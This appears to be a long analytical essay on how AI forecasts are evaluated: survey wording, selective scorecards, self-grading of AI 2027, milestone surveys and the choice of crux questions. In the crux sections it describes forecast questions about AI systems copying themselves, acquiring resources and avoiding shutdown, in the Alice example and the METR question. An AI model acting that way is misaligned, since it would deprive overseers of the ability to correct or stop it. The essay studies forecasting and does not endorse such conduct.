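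The link between outlook and questions is closer in the AI Digest survey, which emphasizes AI research. Epoch AI describes the survey as tracking "something akin to an 'AI 2027 worldview'", which includes serious risks to humanity as well as rapid progress. The AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025, after the survey had begun, so the phrase refers to a general outlook, not a text the question writers used.

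Many of the respondents seem to have shared that outlook. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The question writers and respondents probably came from much the same community. If so, their shared outlook still didn't make the respondents' revenue forecasts accurate.

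Even when software writes the questions, people choose its source material. Bosse and colleagues, for example, gave their AI agents mostly news articles.

### Authors and respondents

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers where they will do the most good. People with ties to it made up 14% of the panel's invitees but 28% of its respondents. These figures describe who answered the questions, not who wrote them.

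Murphy and colleagues defined these ties broadly because they wanted an upper bound. They counted people who endorsed the movement or identified with it, people who had funding ties to it directly or through an employer, and anyone whose work focused on AI safety or catastrophic risks. The institute's own staff would probably count under this definition, whatever they believe, because Open Philanthropy funds their work.

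The medians hardly changed when reweighting lowered the movement's share of the panel to 12%, which is good evidence that its extra respondents did not produce the main results. But reweighting can't test for bias in the choice of questions, because it only changes how much each person's answer counts. For example, if no question covers AI in hospitals, reweighting can't show which group would have forecast it better.

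Murphy and colleagues reweighted the experts' medians, but not the statistical tests of differences between groups, and they did not reweight the superforecasters at all. Reweighting could therefore have changed the number of significant differences between the groups, even with stable medians.

### The three scenarios

In the panel's first wave, the organisers described three scenarios for the level of AI capability reached by the end of 2030. They asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, at that date, as the best match for what had happened.

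| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs AI can do | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all of those that take up to 5 days | All, at least as well as any human freelancer |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels good enough for a major prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Load one in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
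| Experts' average answer | 28% | 49% | 23% |

A capability counted only if AI could do the work about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional in 2025, whether or not anyone was using AI that way.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario was aggressive and described something close to human-level AI. Panellists who expected AI to stall had no scenario that matched their view, and reading three scenarios with impressive AI might have raised everyone's idea of what was normal. She would have made the lowest scenario one in which AI stagnated or improved only modestly.

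As evidence, she cited two forecasts about robots. Metaculus users did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032, and Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst she describes as very optimistic about robotics, expected general-purpose robots in about 2035. But both forecasts seem to concern more capable machines than the slow scenario requires. A robot that slowly loads the dishwasher in a few modern homes, with occasional human help, could arrive years before a reliable one.

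Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, replied that the question did allow for stagnation, because the slow scenario would still be the best match if AI fell short of it. He added that if most panellists had thought the slow scenario was hard to reach, they would presumably have given it more than 28%. Murphy noted that some panellists held the opposite view to Bouchard's and thought the slow scenario had already happened. He said the team had tested a version with a section on current capabilities, but that longer surveys produce worse answers. The panel also answered other questions on which they could predict very little change.

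Bouchard answered that measuring the effect of a question's wording requires at least two versions of the question. Her best example came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. When the organisers asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about the full automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The difference surprised the organisers, but the questions also differed in other ways. For instance, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

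She was right that we can't tell from the panel's results how much the wording mattered. Her doubts about the slow scenario itself have held up less well. She put the chance of AI gaining the capabilities it describes by the end of 2030 at well below 0.1%, but by late 2026 AI systems were often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so at least the software part of the scenario no longer looks remote. This doesn't settle whether the question distorted forecasts in 2025, because a badly worded question can push people towards the right answer.

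The pseudonymous writer titotal developed a separate criticism, which Bouchard had also raised. Panellists had predicted a share of votes, but the institute reported their average answer of 23% as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, and if it doesn't, 10% of them. The expected share is

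0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

The same belief can lead an expert to three different answers. According to titotal, the institute scores the question by squared error, which makes 26% the best answer. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 10%, the share the expert considers most likely. An expert who misread the question and gave a probability would say 20%.

The question was easy to misread because it and its scenarios filled about three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what the organisers wanted. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted that he had misread it. If experts and superforecasters misread the question at different rates, their average answers could differ even if their beliefs about AI were the same.

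The institute corrected both its paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, another of the paper's authors, defended asking about votes. He argued that the institute can check such forecasts in 2030, and that even someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can usefully predict what everyone else will say. He also said that the error did not greatly affect the paper's findings. titotal accepted that the other results stood, but pointed out that this was one of very few questions about AI progress as a whole, and probably the one readers cared about most. titotal suggested asking for each expert's own probability as well as something the institute could score.

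Karger, Kuusela and colleagues used the same three scenarios in their survey but asked for probabilities. Their survey began in October 2025, before Bouchard published her criticism, so the change was not a response to it.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's experts, predicted share of votes | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists, probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters, probability | 45% | 42% | 13% |

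The economists and superforecasters favoured the slow scenario more than the panel's experts had, and the rapid one less. The wording may have contributed to the difference, but these were different people answering a different survey, and economists may expect less of AI than computer scientists do. Bouchard's objection applies to this survey too, since it had no stagnation scenario either. Organisers would have to include a stagnation scenario for a random half of the forecasters to measure the effect of leaving it out. Murphy has said that the institute is testing the effects of wording within the panel.

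By spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute was asking for the probability that more than half of its panellists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence existed. This version of the question still depends on a vote, but its answer is a probability, which the institute can score.

### Whether authorship can change a ranking

The panel's fourth wave and the AI Digest survey show that question writers' concerns influence what a question set covers. None of this evidence shows that the writers affected which group forecast AI better. In the scenario dispute, the outcomes aren't known yet, and a slanted question might have moved both groups' answers by the same amount.

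Question writers have reversed a ranking in another field. In 2010 Zeljka Buturovic and Daniel Klein reported, based on responses to eight survey statements, that American progressives and liberals knew much less economics than conservatives and libertarians. *Ideology and Economic Enlightenment*, a critical reply, argued that seven of the eight were written so that ignorance alone could have produced that result. Other critics complained that some statements challenged left-wing beliefs but none specifically challenged conservative or libertarian ones.

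For *Economic Enlightenment Revisited* (2011), Buturovic and Klein wrote nine more statements to challenge the other side, and put all 17 to a new group of people. Reason's *It's Confirmation Bias All the Way Down* gives the average number of wrong answers on the nine new ones:

| Group | Wrong answers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Progressives | 2.00 |
| Liberals | 2.35 |
| Libertarians | 3.82 |
| Conservatives | 4.00 |
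| Very conservative | 4.57 |

The left-wing groups now did best, and across all 17 statements the groups differed little. Klein publicly retracted his earlier conclusion in a passage that CJR quotes.

Buturovic and Klein wrote both sets of statements, so the reversal came from whose beliefs they set out to challenge. The comparison with forecasting is imperfect because they already had what they considered the right answers, whereas someone writing a question about AI in 2030 does not know the outcome and cannot aim it as precisely at one side.

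A direct test for AI would have teams from different communities, such as AI safety researchers and economists who study how technologies spread, write questions for the same experts and generalists to answer. Each team would follow the same instructions on deadlines and format. The organisers would mix the questions, hide who had written them, and calculate the gap between experts and generalists separately for each team's questions. Because the same people would answer every question, a difference in their overall skill could not explain why the gap differed between the teams' questions.

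Such a test would need many questions. In the earlier invented example, suppose that benchmarks made up 60% of the safety researchers' questions and 20% of the economists'. The experts would lead by 0.036 on the safety researchers' questions, while the generalists would lead by 0.028 on the economists'. The two gaps differ by 0.064. If the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.30 and all the questions are independent, then with n questions from each team

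standard error of the difference = 0.30 × √(2/n)

To reduce this to 0.032, half the difference, the organisers would need about 176 questions from each team, or 352 altogether. At the panel's rate of five or six questions a month, that would take five or six years, or longer if many of the outcomes had the same cause.

To find out how the writers affect the results, the organisers could also let the teams choose their own topics for some questions and assign both teams the same topics for others. If the gaps differed only when the teams chose freely, the choice of topic would be responsible. If they differed on assigned topics too, the organisers could repeat the test with the same data sources and let the teams choose only the thresholds.

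## Scorecards compiled after the event

Someone who compiles a scorecard in 2026 already knows many of the answers when deciding which forecasts to include, unlike someone who writes a question about AI in 2030. The compiler's choice adds a second selection to the one the forecasters made when they chose what to predict.

Suppose AI experts and generalists answered the same 40 questions. On the 10 where something surprising happened, the experts' average Brier score was better by 0.10. On the other 30, where little happened, the generalists' average was better by 0.04. Over all 40 questions, the generalists lead by 0.005, which is close to a tie. A compiler who writes only about the surprises will report a 0.10 lead for the experts, even if every forecast is quoted accurately.

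### Opposite verdicts on AI

In October 2026, Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. By his account, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Two months earlier, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had given nearly the opposite impression. This website, run by the AI Forecast Ledger, records and grades "the loudest public predictions about AI". Its 15 August issue listed 12 claims, of which five had been graded and only one had come true.

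| Claim | Who made it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk | Hit |
| Deep learning outperforms radiologists within five years (made in 2016) | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning | Missed |
| AI writes 90% of code in 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Missed |
| AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Missed |
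| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Missed |

Much of the contrast comes from whose forecasts each compiler used. Todd relied largely on group medians, many of them from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, to which he belongs. Medians rarely attract wide attention. Few people outside the field will have heard that the typical expert expected 31% on FrontierMath, while millions heard Musk's forecasts. If a compiler takes the five boldest statements from a few hundred experts, most of those statements can fail even when the typical expert is too cautious.

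The two compilers also measured error differently. The Ledger scores predictions by whether they came true by the deadline, so one that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never does. Todd considered how late they came true. He thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take between six and 18 months. Most of those promises would be misses under the Ledger's rule, while Todd calls the leaders a little too optimistic.

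All five of the Ledger's settled claims were due by the end of 2025, but several of Todd's most striking examples come from 2026, including the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and the progress in mathematics. The Ledger does list a cautious claim from the AI researcher Yann LeCun that human-level AI is about a decade away, but that claim is still open, so it doesn't yet count either way.

The Ledger's treatment of Hinton shows how much a compiler can decide after the event. He said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The first claim is about capability, but the Ledger graded it by diffusion, counting it as met only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. It cited a 17.3% rise in the number of radiologists in the United States between 2014 and 2023. Headcount is a fair test of Hinton's advice about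 training, but testing the capability claim would mean comparing software with radiologists on the same scans. The Ledger also added the claim only in June 2026, five years after it fell due and long after its failure had become a standard example. Two AI models check each verdict blind, which guards against misgrading but not against bias in which claims are listed.

A simple relation shows what such a list can do to a hit rate:

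odds of a hit on the list = odds of a hit among all claims × (chance of listing a hit / chance of listing a miss)

The AI Forecast Ledger records one hit and four misses. A list would show the same ratio if half of all prominent predictions came true but its compilers were four times as likely to include a miss as a hit. Nobody knows whether the Ledger's compilers favor misses, and with only five claims it hardly matters. Even if they had drawn the five at random, one hit would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The list also changes. By 4 September it had 11 claims instead of 12, and it no longer included one about AI agents earning revenue in 2026.

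The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is an extreme case of this. It has only two statuses, falsified and open, so its hit rate is zero whatever happens. The entries go back to 1958, and some qualify only because the archive added details to the original prediction. For example, in 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second, "either now or in the near future". The archive gave this prediction a deadline of 2021, although Ng had not specified a date.

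Todd had less freedom than this, because the panel's organisers had written his main questions in advance and he had forecast on them himself. He also reports his own errors. Of five panel forecasts, three were within his stated range and two were much too slow, including 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. But he had a stake in the result, since critics had accused him of repeating company hype when he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. Scoring this early also favours bold forecasts, because he could count only events that had already happened and forecasts that had already been exceeded, so he had to leave out the panel's questions on driverless trips in 2027 and drug sales in 2040. He includes the correct forecasts of little effect on GDP and employment, but not in his headline.

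He has weaker evidence for his ranking of the groups than for his finding that nearly everyone was too slow. Superforecasters' and experts' medians on the panel's questions about FrontierMath, work hours and time horizons were too close to justify ranking superforecasters lower. The Ledger can't be used to rank the groups, because none of its five settled claims came from a generalist and its only crowd forecast, from Metaculus, is still open.

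### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

A compiler has less room to choose which predictions to score when they all come from a long published forecast. *AI 2027* made many dated numerical predictions, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, checked all of those for 2025. It expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had AI company valuations reaching $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that figure by October. On a simple calculation, two months of growth in the scenario took six months in reality, a pace of about a third.

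Overall they put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this to about 75%.

The February figure depended on how Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions. Averaging over categories gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the method, while averaging over single predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Suppose a scenario makes six predictions about computing power, all exactly on pace (1.0), and one each about valuations and benchmarks, with paces of 0.3 and 0.5. The average of the eight predictions is 0.85, and the average of the three categories is 0.60. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories, which gave the less favorable figure. This is reasonable, because six predictions about computing power probably share a cause, but nobody had chosen this approach in advance.

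They also had to choose which trajectory to compare with METR's results. The time-horizon graph published with *AI 2027* mistakenly showed a trajectory that their model had not produced. METR's results advanced at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the correct trajectory, but only 0.66 times the pace predicted by the published one. They reported both figures. A stricter grader would use only the published trajectory, since that is what readers saw in April 2025.

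Even an accurate estimate of the pace is an imperfect measure of the authors' skill. Todd points out that the scenario described the course of events they thought most likely, and that their median forecast was later. Events could therefore happen later than in the scenario and still match what they believed.

Some of the verdicts have since reversed, so a compiler could have used *AI 2027* as an example of exaggeration in February and of caution in November. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI was speeding up software research less than the scenario had predicted. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier,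 the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. Revenue was also ahead of the scenario, which gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Thirty-two milestones

Surveys of AI researchers come closer to a fixed list. In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, asked 352 researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Alexander compared their median dates with events in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). He counted six milestones that came earlier than the researchers expected and six that came later, and judged the forecasts "just right" overall.

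The balance between early and late milestones depends on which dates and subjects are counted. Only about half of the milestones could be scored in 2023, because the rest had neither happened nor passed their predicted dates. The researchers had expected all six of the early arrivals in 2026. Of the nine milestones they had expected by the end of 2022, one came on time, three came up to a year late and five had not happened. So the researchers had been too optimistic about the near dates and too pessimistic about some of the later ones. Planned Obsolescence also noticed that games and robotics had progressed more slowly than the researchers expected, and language and programming faster.

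Alexander, who admits that the grading is subjective, also graded two milestones inconsistently. He counts transcribing speech and building 3D models from video as achieved in his table for the 2016 survey, but not in his table for the next survey. Under the second set of grades, four milestones came early instead of six.

That next survey, in the summer of 2022, put identically worded questions to about 740 researchers, few of whom had taken part before. When Alexander wrote in 2023, nine of its milestones had already come earlier than expected. None could have come late yet, because every median date in the survey was 2024 or later.

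A better test is how surprising the early arrivals were. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance that the milestone would be reached so soon. If their forecasts were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should arrive that early. Three of the nine had happened before the survey began, which may have confused respondents, but excluding those still leaves at least five surprises. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey, achieved all five. The researchers' median forecasts had placed them four to ten years away. These five milestones are strong evidence that the researchers did not foresee ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence about their judgement of AI in general.

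The researchers' forecasting habits had changed less than the technology. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later, so the researchers were partly repeating their earlier estimates of how many years away it was. They tended to place anything that sounded moderately hard five or ten years away, which happened to be about right in 2016.

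The surveys continued with almost the same questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covered 2,778 researchers, and the organisers had by then widened the pool from two publication venues to six, according to its *FAQ*. Another survey, in December 2024, reached more than 1,000. Todd reports that its median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. He adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, some 28 years early, though the result has not yet been formally validated.

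Todd chose this question from the survey after he knew that result. Someone whose median is 30 years away might reasonably give a 3% chance to the first two years. On a list of 32 such questions, about one milestone would be reached that early even if the forecasters were perfectly calibrated, and someone compiling a scorecard afterwards could pick it out. A complete scorecard would also have to include two tasks from the same list that the 2016 researchers had expected robots to achieve in 2026: running a 5-kilometre race faster than any human and assembling any Lego set.

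Other evidence suggests that the researchers misjudged AI's progress in mathematics, though. In 2016 their median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, so both medians were far too late. Alexander's verdict of "just right" did not account for this mistake, one of the researchers' largest, because AI had not yet reached the milestone in 2023.

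### What a scorecard of the two groups would need

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, shows how grading a fixed list of predictions changes the hit rate. Each issue ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following issue grades all of them as originally worded. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly true ones, compared with 20% on the Ledger.

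Graders still have to use judgement once the list of predictions is fixed. The authors, who grade their own work, counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the predictions made in 2025. The hit rate for that year is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay predicting human-level AI by 2027, limits the grader's discretion by stating in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

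Both groups also need to answer the same questions, as forecasts about mathematics show. The researchers' median was 2054, while the crowd's median on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. That looks like a win for generalists by almost two decades, and on a stricter question, since it requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. But only 17 people had answered it, and some of them may work on AI. A compiler could equally represent the experts by the panel of Murphy and colleagues, whose median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040. Most of the generalists' apparent lead would then disappear. The compiler could also quote a single enthusiast. *2025 in AI predictions*, another list of graded claims, includes someone who gave a 60% chance that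 one particular series of models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. Depending on the choice, experts appear decades too slow, roughly level with the generalists or too fast.

The last requirement is to count every forecast, including those about events that did not happen. Hit rates are a poor way to do this because they ignore how confident people were. Yudkowsky's hit came from a bet with the researcher Paul Christiano, and a person can sensibly take a bet at good odds on an event they think unlikely. Scoring the probabilities people gave avoids this problem. If an expert gives ten events a 20% chance each and two happen, a list of hits and misses shows eight misses, although the forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

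The panel already has most of what such a scorecard needs, because its experts and superforecasters answered the same questions before the outcomes were known. Its organisers could announce a scoring date, such as the end of 2027, and commit to scoring every question due by then and none due later. The scorecard would then include the questions on FrontierMath and driverless trips, and the Millennium question whose rules almost guarantee a No, regardless of which had made the news.

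## Experiments in choosing questions that divide the two sides

The panel's experts and superforecasters gave almost the same forecasts on many questions, so even scoring every question would leave much of their disagreement untested. In two other projects, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change what one or both sides believe about whether AI will destroy or nearly destroy humanity by 2100.

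### How much an answer is worth

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but a question that resolves in 2030 may provide some evidence about it. The institute measures that evidence by the question's value of information, which is how far a forecaster expects the answer to move their probability of the larger event. If U is the larger event and C is a yes to the crux, then

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

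Here P(U|C) is the forecaster's probability of U if the crux resolves yes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a probability has moved from p to q:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her 20% to 28%. If it doesn't, she must lower it to 15.7%, because the two possible new probabilities, weighted by their likelihood, have to average 20%. With logarithms to base 10:

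- Yes: 0.28 log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 log(0.72/0.80) = 0.0080
- No: 0.157 log(0.157/0.20) + 0.843 log(0.843/0.80) = 0.0027
- Value of information: 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045

Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to Alice on this scale, the maximum for any question. Her question is worth 2.1% of that.

The maximum is much smaller for someone who is already nearly certain. A person who gives the catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of their estimate ever rising above 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Percentages of the maximum allow a comparison between such a person and Alice.

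Frankel and Kamenica (2019) prove in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* that no decision problem values information by the plain distance between the old and new probabilities, though that would be simpler to measure. Some decision problems do value it by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and others by squared distance, which corresponds to the Brier score. By squared distance, Alice's question is worth 0.0034 out of a possible 0.16, or about 2.2%, so the choice between these two measures hardly matters in her case. The institute preferred Kullback–Leibler divergence, which uses logarithms, because it considers a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

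In decision analysis, "value of information" means how much an answer would improve a decision, as LessWrong's *Value of Information* explains. The institute's version measures only changes in belief, so an answer could change Alice's beliefs a lot without changing anything she does.

### Questions from expert interviews

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether interviews with experts produce more informative questions than forecasting websites do. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI or existential risk for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then thought of events that were at least 10% likely by a date such as 2030 and would make them much more worried, chose the best one, and said what their probability of extinction would be if it happened. Repeating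 this for later dates produced a conditional tree, a branching diagram of events and the probabilities that follow from them.

The researchers turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria. They had found the experts through their funders and their own networks. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the risk of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%.

Eight superforecasters then rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. Five of the researchers' colleagues, standing in for worried experts, ranked the questions separately. The researchers used both sets of answers to draw up a shortlist, on which the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes a question. The superforecasters also rated popular AI questions from Metaculus and from Manifold, a prediction market website. The final comparison covered 13 interview questions and ten website questions,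 including these:

| Question | Source | Average share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the world's response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
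| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | Websites | 0.28% |
| AI passes a Turing test set by a well-known bet before 2030 | Websites | 0.27% |
| AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year on its own by 2030 | Interviews | 0.02% |

Among questions resolving in 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions (p = 0.025, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 40). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

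The website questions were easy to outperform because the sites' users had not been trying to write questions about extinction, and the popular questions included some on AI-made films and chess. The researchers also chose the website questions mainly for popularity, whereas most of the 13 interview questions had passed a filter for informativeness, based partly on quick ratings by the same eight people. Two of the 13 came at random from the lower-rated part of the original list, and they scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the best website questions. The result therefore doesn't show that a typical question from the interviews is nine times as informative as a popular website question.

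One superforecaster's answer also had a large effect. This person gave only a 0.5% chance that AI would stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030, but would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. The question was therefore worth 25% of the maximum for this person, but an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. Without this answer, the advantage of the 2030 interview questions would fall from about nine times to about six.

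The ratings also came from one side of the dispute, eight superforecasters who put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average. All had taken part in the institute's other project, a long debate with people who were far more worried, so their answers show what would change the minds of a few well-informed sceptics. Eleven worried experts rated some of the shortlisted questions, with four to six answering each, and their preferences differed. A lack of any safely aligned, human-level AI by 2070 was worth 14.7% of the maximum to the experts but 0.4% to the superforecasters. On average, the superforecasters would find that outcome slightly reassuring, perhaps because they would take it to mean nobody had built human-level AI at all.

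The question about AI buying goods was one of the two random picks. It ranked last for the superforecasters among the 2030 interview questions but second for the experts, so the filter may have removed other questions that experts would have valued. The experts rated only two of the website questions, too few to show whether the ninefold advantage would hold for experts.

The interviews changed the mix of subjects. About 48% of the topic labels the researchers gave to website questions were for AI capabilities or investment, and 7% were for harm caused by AI. For the interview questions, the figures were 36% and 20%. An organiser who takes AI questions from popular websites will therefore tend to get a set that leans towards capability.

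### Twenty-two people look for a crux

The debate was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to establish what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ran it for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. They chose participants by their views on AI risk. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Several of them also had strong forecasting records. The project therefore compared people with opposing views on AI risk, and only roughly compared experts with generalists.

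The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held about 35 moderated video calls in pairs. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%.

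The debate caused little of even that small change in forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the growing attention to AI from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's main arguments well, so simple misunderstanding does not explain why they still disagreed.

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them. They developed a few into fuller questions, on which participants spent about an hour each. To find questions that would bring the sides together, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much each pair of opponents currently disagreed and subtracted how much they would disagree, on average, once the answer was known. The result, called the value of discrimination, is positive if the answer is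 expected to reduce the disagreement and negative if it is expected to increase it.

The strongest crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI systems can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Counting both its short and long versions, this question was the best for narrowing the gap in 49 of the 121 possible pairs. The pair in the middle of the ranking were a sceptic and a concerned participant whom the researchers called Blake and Yael.

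| | Blake's probability of catastrophe | Yael's probability of catastrophe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought a yes was 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22.2% by taking the geometric mean of the odds, and calculated that the gap would shrink on average from 22.7 points to about 21.5, a reduction of 1.2 points, or 5.35%. The 5.35% figure comes from their logarithmic measure of disagreement. Weighting the two possible gaps in ordinary percentage points gives a reduction of about 1.0 point, or 4.6%.

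The reduction also depends on whose probability of a yes one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the average gap afterwards is still 22.7 points, because she cannot expect her own view to move in a particular direction and Blake's hardly moves. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points, because Blake expects Yael to move partway toward Blake's view. The crux narrows the gap only because they disagree about what METR will find, and that disagreement would also make the crux useful for comparing their accuracy.

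Most of the narrowing between the two groups would come from the concerned group becoming slightly less worried if METR did not find these abilities, rather than from both groups moving to the middle. In that case, the concerned group's median forecast would fall from 25% to 22.8%. If METR did find them, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Both groups thought this outcome less likely, with the median sceptic giving it a 1% chance and the median concerned participant a 25% chance.

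The next-best crux by the same measure was whether the computing power needed to match the best results in a major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. The question most likely to widen the gap was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. That would matter a great deal to the concerned group but not at all to the median sceptic.

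For each side, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, that question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more.

Several familiar topics were almost useless as cruxes. The median participant on each side would learn nothing about the risk from whether American economic growth averaged 4% a year, whether AI wrote published review articles and popular apps, or whether the government required tests before release. The concerned group gave a 65% chance that AI would reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030, and the sceptics gave 70%. A tournament of such questions could therefore fail to test what the two sides disagreed about.

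Timing explains part of this, because a disagreement that is largely about the date of a distant event leaves few signs by 2030. The median participant on each side gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected it in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the median forecast of severe harm from AI was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

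These results all rely on people knowing how they would react to events that have not happened, and there is some evidence that they don't. The concerned group made a ten-minute forecast and later a one-hour forecast on whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. In the ten-minute forecast, the median participant expected this to raise their probability of catastrophe to 37%, but in the one-hour forecast, the median participant expected it to lower that probability to 17%. Concerned participants also rarely expected new policies to change their minds much, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because of how governments were responding.

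Participants may also picture different events when they imagine a question resolving yes. Will Aldred, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the interview study, asked why a warning from a harmful AI system should make experts more worried, when it might also push governments to act. Forecasters have to weigh both effects, so two people who would react identically to the same disaster can still give different answers if one imagines a competent response and the other doesn't.

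### The Olympiad bet

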